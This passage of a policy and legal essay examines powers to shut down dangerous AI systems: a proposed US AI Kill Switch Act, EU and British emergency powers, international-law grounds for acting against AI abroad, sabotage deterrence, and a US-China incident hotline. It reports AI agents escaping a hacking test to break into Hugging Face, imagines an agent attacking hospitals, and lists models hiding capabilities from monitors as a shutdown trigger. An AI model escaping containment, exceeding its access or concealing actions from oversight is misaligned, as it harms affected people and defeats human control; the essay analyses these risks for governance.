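The order continued to affect companies after it ended. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share their models with the government first. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order that set out a voluntary early-access scheme and disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the threat of another withdrawal turned the scheme into a licensing requirement in practice. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 broadly only after the government approved it in July.

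The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, and some of its worries are hypothetical, such as a president giving one party early access to a model before an election. But it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and its point about leverage is convincing. The administration reportedly completed the scheme in early August but didn't publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) observed that outsiders still didn't know which models the scheme covered, who had access to it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

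### The AI Kill Switch Act

Congress could replace this improvisation with a law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The events of June support making the process clearer.

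The text in the U.S. House of Representatives would require large AI companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down entirely. Besides the $500 million revenue threshold for companies, the technology itself must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop. Each year, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of who and what is covered, so the Act's reach could change without another vote in Congress.

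The Secretary could give an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
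- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Three of these don't require any harm, a big improvement on the reporting laws. But the last two are so broad that a determined official could probably find an incident in almost any advanced model. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

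The Secretary must also consider requiring companies to be able to take milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling a single capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. That last option could keep a pharmacy open while the newest model is off. These measures are meant for a *credible risk* of an incident, but under the Act the Secretary can give an emergency order only after an incident has happened. If a company foresaw an incident and refused to slow its system down, the Secretary might have to wait until the incident happened to order it to.

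Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has to agree. All three serve the same president. For the coalition test, the Secretary counts as one voter and the other two as advisers. The Act still requires more consultation than the June procedure, which requires none.

A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model weights and records, tell users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would verify compliance, for instance by inspection, and report to Congress. The report has no deadline.

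A company could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million for other violations, in each case after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. These sums would deter a company that only just meets the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so it might lose less money by paying the penalty than by switching the model off. Against the largest developers, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the law is more useful than the penalties.

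The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days. The Act gives customers no such right, sets no expiry date for orders and provides no compensation.

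The Act is still better than what happened in June because it names the triggers, requires proportionality and a report to Congress, and provides a route to court. Adding an automatic end date and a reviewer outside the administration would remove its worst faults.

However, the Act might not have applied in June. Tricking a model into finding vulnerabilities isn't one of the four kinds of incident unless it causes enormous damage, and the Amazon researchers' work might have counted as structured testing anyway. Commerce could still have used export controls, because the Act doesn't restrict them. The Center for American Progress is right that limits on emergency orders should apply whatever legal authority the government uses.

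By 5 October, at least eleven other representatives, two of them Republicans, had joined Lieu in sponsoring the bill, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk. The tracker listed no recorded votes. Like the Senate's antitrust bill, Lieu's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Systems the Act would miss

Lieu's copy of the Act is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The sponsors introduced the Act two days after the announcement, and news coverage presented it as a response. But the Act might not cover OpenAI's hacking test and unreleased model, much as the Californian and European reporting laws did not, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies only to technology that a company makes available to others.

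The government could argue that the exercise no longer counted as a test once the agents got out. The Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which Hugging Face's servers were not. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the exclusion still applied. Congress could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends once a system reaches a network outside the test, and by covering unreleased models explicitly.

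Small deployers are a bigger gap. On the Saturday night, the Secretary could give an order only to the developer, if it is large enough, and the agent would keep running on its second model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so the second model's developer couldn't help. The Act also wouldn't cover a criminal with stolen weights. Nor would it cover a hobbyist, because it exempts companies and people who offer or run the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

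The Act would therefore mostly apply to companies that an official could already reach by phone. It would still be useful, since those companies run the most capable models and have the most users. But export controls won't cover the other companies in a domestic attack, because an American firm whose agent attacks American hospitals exports nothing. Congress would need to let the Secretary, or preferably a judge, give short orders to whoever controls the machines, however small the deployer is.

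### A higher bar for emergency orders

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes stricter limits. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to produce a written finding of broad, ongoing harm. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would assess the danger, and the export-control bureau could act only on CAISI's written finding.

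The best of these ideas is to separate the people who assess the danger from those who give the order. In June, that would have forced somebody to write down what Fable could do that other models couldn't. But both bodies belong to the Commerce Department, so CAISI would need protection from a secretary who wanted a particular answer. The proposal also notes that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if doing so can lead to a shutdown, and recommends that the thresholds for review not depend on what firms volunteer.

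Requiring *ongoing harm* goes too far, because it prevents the government from acting before harm begins. It suits a dispute like the one over Fable, where people can still test the model and argue about the results. For an escaped agent, the written finding should be enough if it describes an observed loss of control.

Thirty days is also a long time to suspend a model with hundreds of millions of users. The June order lasted nineteen days, so this limit would not have shortened it. A limit of a few days, with renewal by someone outside the department, would be stricter.

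Officials would also need a way to judge how bad a bypass is. Anthropic is drafting a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a bypass on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. Companies shouldn't have final say over a scale that determines when the government may switch off their products, but CAISI could adopt the four measures and do its own scoring.

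### European and British powers

The EU already has a public process. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026, it can also fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which equals 75 days of penalties at the Kill Switch Act's highest rate.

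The Commission can first evaluate the model with help from independent experts, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make the developer's promises legally binding through a formal decision. Anthropic's promises to Lutnick, by contrast, came out of private negotiations, and the public learned of them from his letter. The EU's Court of Justice can review the Commission's fines.

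This procedure does better than the June order on independent evidence and on hearing the other side. However, it suits disputes that last months, but the hospitals have only hours. It also targets developers of models on the European market, so it would do little about an agent running on rented machines. A developer could comply by leaving Europe and continuing everywhere else.

Britain has a faster power under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which was not written for AI. The Act lets ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which can include disruption of health services. Ministers must be satisfied that existing law would be too weak or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate. The regulations could probably require a British cloud company to disconnect an agent that was disabling hospitals across a region, whoever had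 deployed it.

The limits are stricter than in any of the American proposals. Regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Parliament can also amend or cancel the regulations. People outside the government therefore vote within days of the action, which neither the June order nor the Kill Switch Act requires.

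An incident at only a few hospitals might not meet the threshold, and nobody knows how quickly ministers would use the power. No British government used it in the Act's first twenty years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials would be drafting the regulations for the first time on a Saturday night, with the agent already inside the hospitals' systems. They should therefore write a version for AI emergencies now and rehearse it with the cloud companies that would have to carry it out.

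## When may states act against an AI system in another state?

Britain can't use its emergency regulations to switch off a machine in another country. Suppose the agent attacking the hospitals runs on machines abroad, and the government there has seen the hospitals' evidence but refuses to disconnect the machines. That government may think the evidence is forged, or the security firm may do work for its intelligence service.

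The hospitals' government still has options, from a phone call to an air strike. Some are lawful in any case. The rest break an obligation to the host state, so they need an excuse that international law recognises. *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the UN's body of legal experts, the International Law Commission, contains most of those excuses. Its articles aren't a treaty, but lawyers generally accept most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

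| Measure | When it needs no excuse | What might excuse it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or request for help | Always | Not needed |
| Sanctions | If no treaty protects the trade | Countermeasures, or a Security Council decision |
| Denial of chips or cloud services | If no treaty protects the supply | Countermeasures, or a Security Council decision |
| Cyber operation against the machines | If the host consents | Countermeasures or necessity, or the grounds for force if it does enough damage |
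| Physical force | If the host consents | Self-defence, or Security Council authorisation |

### Warnings, sanctions and chips

A warning is easy to give and strengthens the legal case for any later action. A state isn't automatically responsible for what a private firm does. Under the Commission's articles, it becomes responsible if the firm acts on its instructions or under its control, or if the state adopts the firm's conduct as its own. But in 1949 the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. Once the host government has the hospitals' logs, it can't claim it didn't know. Governments still disagree about how far this duty applies to computer networks.

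A request also gives the host a chance to consent, and consent makes an act lawful as long as the act stays within what the host agreed to. For example, a government with no engineers on duty might let foreign experts disconnect six machines remotely, but that consent wouldn't allow them to search the firm's files.

Governments may stop trading with a country for almost any reason unless they have promised not to. Trade agreements contain many such promises, usually with an exception for national security. The Security Council can also order every UN member to impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto the order.

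Denying a country AI chips works slowly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the superintelligence agreement led by the United States and China, expects a country outside the coalition to lose its chips gradually as they wear out and become obsolete. That would be years too late for the hospitals. North Korea still has nuclear weapons despite the sanctions that the team cites as a good example of how the world deals with a country that pursues dangerous technology.

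Cutting off cloud services can be much faster. If a company based in the hospitals' country owns the machines, that country's government may be able to order the company to suspend the customer, wherever the machines are. In November 2026 the United States restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but the United States didn't need their agreement to regulate the suppliers.

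### Countermeasures

If no friendly company controls the machines, the hospitals' government may consider hacking into them. This would normally violate the host's sovereignty. A *countermeasure* is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach of its obligations. Article 22 of the International Law Commission's text recognises the excuse, and Articles 49 to 54 set its conditions:

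- An injured state may act, and only against the state responsible for the breach.
- The aim must be to get that state to comply.
- The measure must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It can't involve the threat or use of force, or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must be in proportion to the injury.
- The injured state must first call on the other to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it urgently needs to protect its rights.
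- It must stop as soon as the other state complies.

These conditions are close to the limited mandate that companies would need, though they include no fixed end date or automatic review.

The hospitals' government could argue that the host broke its duty by knowingly allowing the attack. Disconnecting the machines for a few days would then be much easier to defend than wiping them. But countermeasures are supposed to put pressure on the host, and disconnecting the machines does what the host should have done itself. The hospitals' government would have a stronger case if it offered to let the host take over as soon as it was ready to keep the agent offline.

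Timing is a bigger obstacle. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event happens. So other states cannot take countermeasures over a project just because it might cause harm next year, unless the host state has promised not to allow such projects. This is one of the best reasons for a treaty on dangerous AI, because the treaty would make the project itself a breach.

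The law is also hard to reconcile with the coalition test. If the agent has broken into hospitals in nine countries, each is an injured state and can respond. A tenth country with no victims is probably a better judge of the evidence, but it may have no right to join the response. A United Nations compilation on the articles confirms that Article 54 leaves open whether uninjured states may take such measures in the general interest. The tenth country could examine the evidence and vote, while the other nine carry out the operation.

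### Necessity

The host state may have done nothing wrong. For example, the agent may have copied itself to a small country that doesn't know how to remove it and can't decide whether to accept help. Under Article 25, a state may plead *necessity* even against an innocent state if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community. A state that contributed to the emergency can't plead necessity.

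The best precedent is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967, outside British territorial waters, and began spilling oil. After other attempts to deal with the oil failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn what remained. Britain never claimed necessity by name, but no state protested, and governments later agreed a convention on when a coastal state may intervene. The case has much in common with a runaway AI agent, since the danger was obvious, no government was hostile and there was no time to wait for the owner. The important difference is that the tanker wasn't in another country.

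Courts have been strict about necessity. Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, citing the danger to the environment. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity exists in law but rejected Hungary's plea, partly because Hungary had other ways to deal with the problem. The Court added, with good reason, that a state can't be the only judge of its own necessity. Germany used the plea to justify occupying Belgium in 1914. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017), which discusses cyber operations, also warns of a high risk of abuse, because the plea can override the rights of states that bear no responsibility for the danger.

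In the hospital case, a plea of necessity could cover disconnecting six machines if people might die and the hospitals couldn't block the agent themselves. It wouldn't cover disabling a data centre that hospitals in the host state depend on. Even when necessity excuses the act, Article 27 leaves open whether the acting state owes compensation. A government's plea would be easier to believe if it offered at the outset to pay for the damage.

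### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A state can't justify force as a countermeasure, and most lawyers think it can't plead necessity either. Apart from consent, that leaves two justifications. The Security Council can authorise force, as it did over Libya, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

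Many governments treat a cyberattack as an armed attack only if its effects are comparable to those of a bombing. An AI agent's theft of hospital records for ransom wouldn't qualify. Shutting down intensive care in nine hospitals might, but states disagree about whether the victims' government could then use force in a country whose government is merely unwilling to stop a private attacker. It is also unclear whether something no human intended can be an armed attack.

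Self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. Whether a state may act before an attack is more controversial, and the usual starting point is the case of the *Caroline*, an American ship that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed it. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". *The Merits of the Case* (Forcese, 2018) describes the three requirements that lawyers have drawn from Webster's letters: necessity, proportionality and imminence. Scholars still disagree about whether the British raid met them.

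Some lawyers read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait until it is attacked. Others accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The UN panel that proposed the five criteria in 2004 agreed with the second group, but said that a state facing a more distant threat should take its case to the Security Council. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously condemned the strike.

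### Is building superintelligence an attack?

Article XII of MIRI's draft agreement goes further, relying on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter to justify pre-emptive protective actions. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, these actions could target any country credibly moving towards superintelligence, whether or not it had signed the agreement.

Existing law doesn't support a claim of self-defense in most cases. A government training a dangerous model hasn't attacked anyone, and it may honestly believe that the model will be safe. States have built thousands of nuclear weapons, and the law hasn't treated building them as an armed attack. A training run can also take months, which leaves other states time to deliberate. The claim is much stronger if a government is about to use a powerful system against another country, or if a system is already out of control and doing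 damage on the scale of a war.

But an attack by a superintelligence might leave nobody to defend. Webster could accept waiting because a supply ship can't quickly destroy a country. Some governments and lawyers already interpret imminence more loosely, considering how severe an attack would be and whether the victim will have another chance to prevent it. By that reasoning, the last chance to stop a superintelligence might come well before it exists.

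This is a serious argument, and if MIRI is right about the danger, it is hard to see why people should die to uphold a rule from a nineteenth-century letter. But the argument changes only when a state may respond to an attack, and doesn't show that anyone is planning one. It would also have justified the United States bombing Soviet nuclear plants in 1948, and in an AI race, each side could use it to justify attacking the other at the same time.

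MIRI's reasoning fits necessity better than self-defence, because necessity doesn't require an attacker. The International Court of Justice said in the Danube case that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Few experts would say that about superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's founders, puts the chance that AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, which is alarming but not certain. A government racing to build its own superintelligence would also have trouble pleading necessity, because it would have contributed to the emergency. And necessity probably can't excuse bombing anyway. Self-defence does permit force, but only in response to an attack, so neither plea covers a pre-emptive strike.

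The Security Council could authorise force against a dangerous AI system before any attack, because it can act against any "threat to the peace". But the United States and China, the countries most likely to build such a system, can each veto that decision.

### States that never signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty on dangerous AI systems would create no obligations for a state that hadn't agreed to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so building nuclear weapons didn't breach it.

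Members of MIRI's coalition could give up some of their own rights by consenting in advance to inspections, and even to foreign engineers disabling their machines, and by promising not to retaliate. They could also refuse to sell chips to outsiders. But if they bombed a data centre in a country that had never signed the agreement, that country would keep all its rights under the UN Charter, including the right to defend itself and to ask its allies for help, even if the coalition called the strike a "protective action".

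The draft would also allow protective actions against a country that withdraws and then races to build superintelligence. This is slightly easier to defend, because the country once agreed to the clause. But the Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it, so a general licence for members to bomb one another would have a weak legal basis.

A ban could bind states that haven't joined it if it became customary law, which happens when enough states follow a rule because they believe the law requires it. That usually takes years, and states that object consistently from the beginning can stay exempt.

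### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think states will sabotage one another's AI projects whether or not the law permits it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence could invent weapons that let it dominate every other state. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to do this, so they would threaten to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government knows this, none should try to win the race.

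The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM relies on sabotage before a project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the idea, compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are easy targets because they need huge, hot data centres that are hard to bury, depend on fragile supply chains, and often have poor security.

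Under this proposal, states would say in advance which activities would provoke them, agree on a set of escalating responses that starts with mild sabotage, and avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Its proponents hope that inspections would eventually replace much of the spying. The arrangement would have to last only a few years, until states can agree on something more stable.

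Sabotage violates the host state's rights unless one of the excuses applies, and the UN Charter bans threatening force as well as using it. Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect norms to change once governments understand the danger. That may well happen, but for now their self-defence argument has the same legal weakness as MIRI's claim.

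#### Can rivals see what is happening?

MAIM works only if governments can tell when a rival is getting close. Jason Ross Arnold points out that they may not be able to, and that a sudden advance could surprise them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals anyway, and that not knowing how far rivals have got would be dangerous in any AI race.

Both points are true, but neither shows that MAIM would work when states can see little of each other's AI activity. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to discover that its own agents were responsible, even though it could read their transcripts. A foreign agency would have to do better with less information. It would probably notice a new data centre the size of a small town, but could easily misjudge what the computers inside were doing.

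#### Where is the red line?

The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the gap at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line if necessary.

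Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a line needn't be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. But the automation of research is more gradual than a blackout and harder to see. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in November 2026 that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It cited companies' growing use of AI to build their next models. It is hard to say at what point in this process a Chinese or American general should have responded. Since Hendrycks and Khoja say that most leading companies plan to cross the line, a vague threat may not make them stop.

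#### Does it matter who did it?

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, including reliable retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage works even if the target can't identify the saboteur. A government that expects its data centre to fail has less reason to build one.

That answers the objection about deterring the project, but it doesn't help with what happens after an attack. A government whose data centre burns down will suspect somebody, and a third country could sabotage an American project hoping that Washington would blame Beijing. Karl Mueller worries about the reverse problem, that covert attackers won't fear punishment, in *Averting Attacks Against AGI Development*, his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*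 (2025). Secrecy also makes review impossible. A state that uses force in self-defence has to report it to the Security Council, and no reviewer can ask an anonymous saboteur for evidence.

#### Would the threat deter anyone, or start a war?

Rehman and colleagues, like Abecassis, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter a determined government. A government that stops loses its project just as it would if somebody sabotaged it, but continuing at least gives it a chance of winning.

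Suppose a government values winning at $1 trillion, and continuing costs $50 billion more than stopping. If sabotage succeeds 90% of the time, the government still has a 10% chance of winning, worth $100 billion, so it gains $50 billion on average by continuing. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter it. These figures are invented, but the required success rate rises with the value of winning, which MAIM assumes is enormous.

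Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping the project. A rival that had to protect itself would have less money for research, and might choose less provocative methods. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions. They doubt that any government would race at all costs. Their response is reasonable, but it describes a way to slow a race, which is a more modest claim than the name suggests.

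Rehman and colleagues also fear an early attack based on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger comes from the race, not from MAIM, which would reduce it through warnings and agreed steps. They are partly right, because generals will plan for sabotage anyway. But MAIM lets every capable state act on its own judgement. If four states each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a rival is about to win, the chance that at least one does so is about 19%. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse, and here it applies to the measure with the worst consequences. Unlike Iran, China could also retaliate against the United States with nuclear weapons.

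The fear behind such an attack might be mistaken. In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon argues that advanced AI probably won't let any state disarm a nuclear rival. A first strike would be immensely complicated, nobody could test it properly, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, states have less reason for sabotage than MAIM assumes. Mueller answers that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief could also start a war.

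Another drawback is that projects that foreign spies can enter easily are also easier for criminals to enter. Hendrycks and Khoja object mainly to fortification that looks like preparation for a fight, so developers could still protect their model weights from theft. But security measures that keep out thieves will often keep out saboteurs too.

Even if MAIM worked, it would do little to protect the hospitals, because it targets giant projects that are still unfinished. The agent is already running and needs only a few machines.

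### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

States are less likely to strike by mistake if they can ask each other what is going on. The United States and China began formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. American delegates wanted to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side treated this as almost theoretical and moved the discussion to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In Peru that November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

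Anthropic's Mythos model revived interest in cooperation on AI between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, because both governments feared its use as a cyberweapon. The two presidents met in Washington in September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Over the next day, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents in separate statements. The White House published the American statement as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the channel probably isn't limited to the kind of system MIRI fears.

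In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China were creating a direct line to notify each other quickly of serious incidents involving their models, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the line was working. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, on what the governments still had to settle, including what counts as an incident and who would staff each end of the line.

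Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. A government can't warn the other about an incident it doesn't know about, and this is a real weakness on the American side, where the breach of Hugging Face didn't meet California's reporting threshold.

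Suppose OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hospital in July 2026 instead of Hugging Face. Beijing might have called Washington on 13 July to ask whether it was under attack. Washington could truthfully have replied that it had ordered no attack, though it couldn't yet have said whose agents they were. The call would still have helped, because the two governments could have started comparing records and would both have had a reason to hold back.

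Political disputes can also close a hotline. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that China suspended a military line in August 2022 after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023, but rarely used it. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new crisis-communication group on 2 and 3 November 2026. An AI channel would be safest if technical staff ran it and both sides promised to keep it open during unrelated disputes.

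The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

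The channel lets one government tell the other about an incident. It doesn't oblige either to share logs, answer by a deadline or disconnect anything, and none of this provides a procedure for joint action.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain's proposal would include more countries. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI among the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. It doesn't yet have a text. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails:

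- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors.

"Step in" is the closest the outline comes to an emergency power, but it doesn't explain who may step in when the system is in another country and that country's government refuses. The reporting guardrail would be more useful because it could give governments the information that a hotline needs.

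Burnham wants leaders to sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, but acknowledges that the world can't wait that long to act. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. American support is doubtful. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes a September post in which Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

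Nicolas Miailhe, who organises meetings between governments and AI companies, is more hopeful that a modest first agreement can lead to a binding one. He points out in The Korea Times that the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no binding limits on chemicals and only established common definitions and a forum for comparing data. Two years later, it led to the Montreal Protocol, which did set binding limits. By then researchers had found a hole in the ozone layer, and it was easier to agree that the hole existed than it would be to agree that an AI system is out of control.

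The hotline could become a procedure if governments added a few promises to it. Each could promise to answer a request for help within an hour and to compare records within six. Each could also consent in advance to disconnecting machines on its territory for 72 hours when both countries' records show that an agent there is attacking hospitals, power stations or nuclear command systems. The host's own engineers would disconnect the machines, and the other government would see the traffic stop. Neither government would then have to prove that it was acting in self-defence. But the procedure would depend on the host keeping its promise, and a government that was using the agent deliberately would have good reason to say that its records showed no attack.
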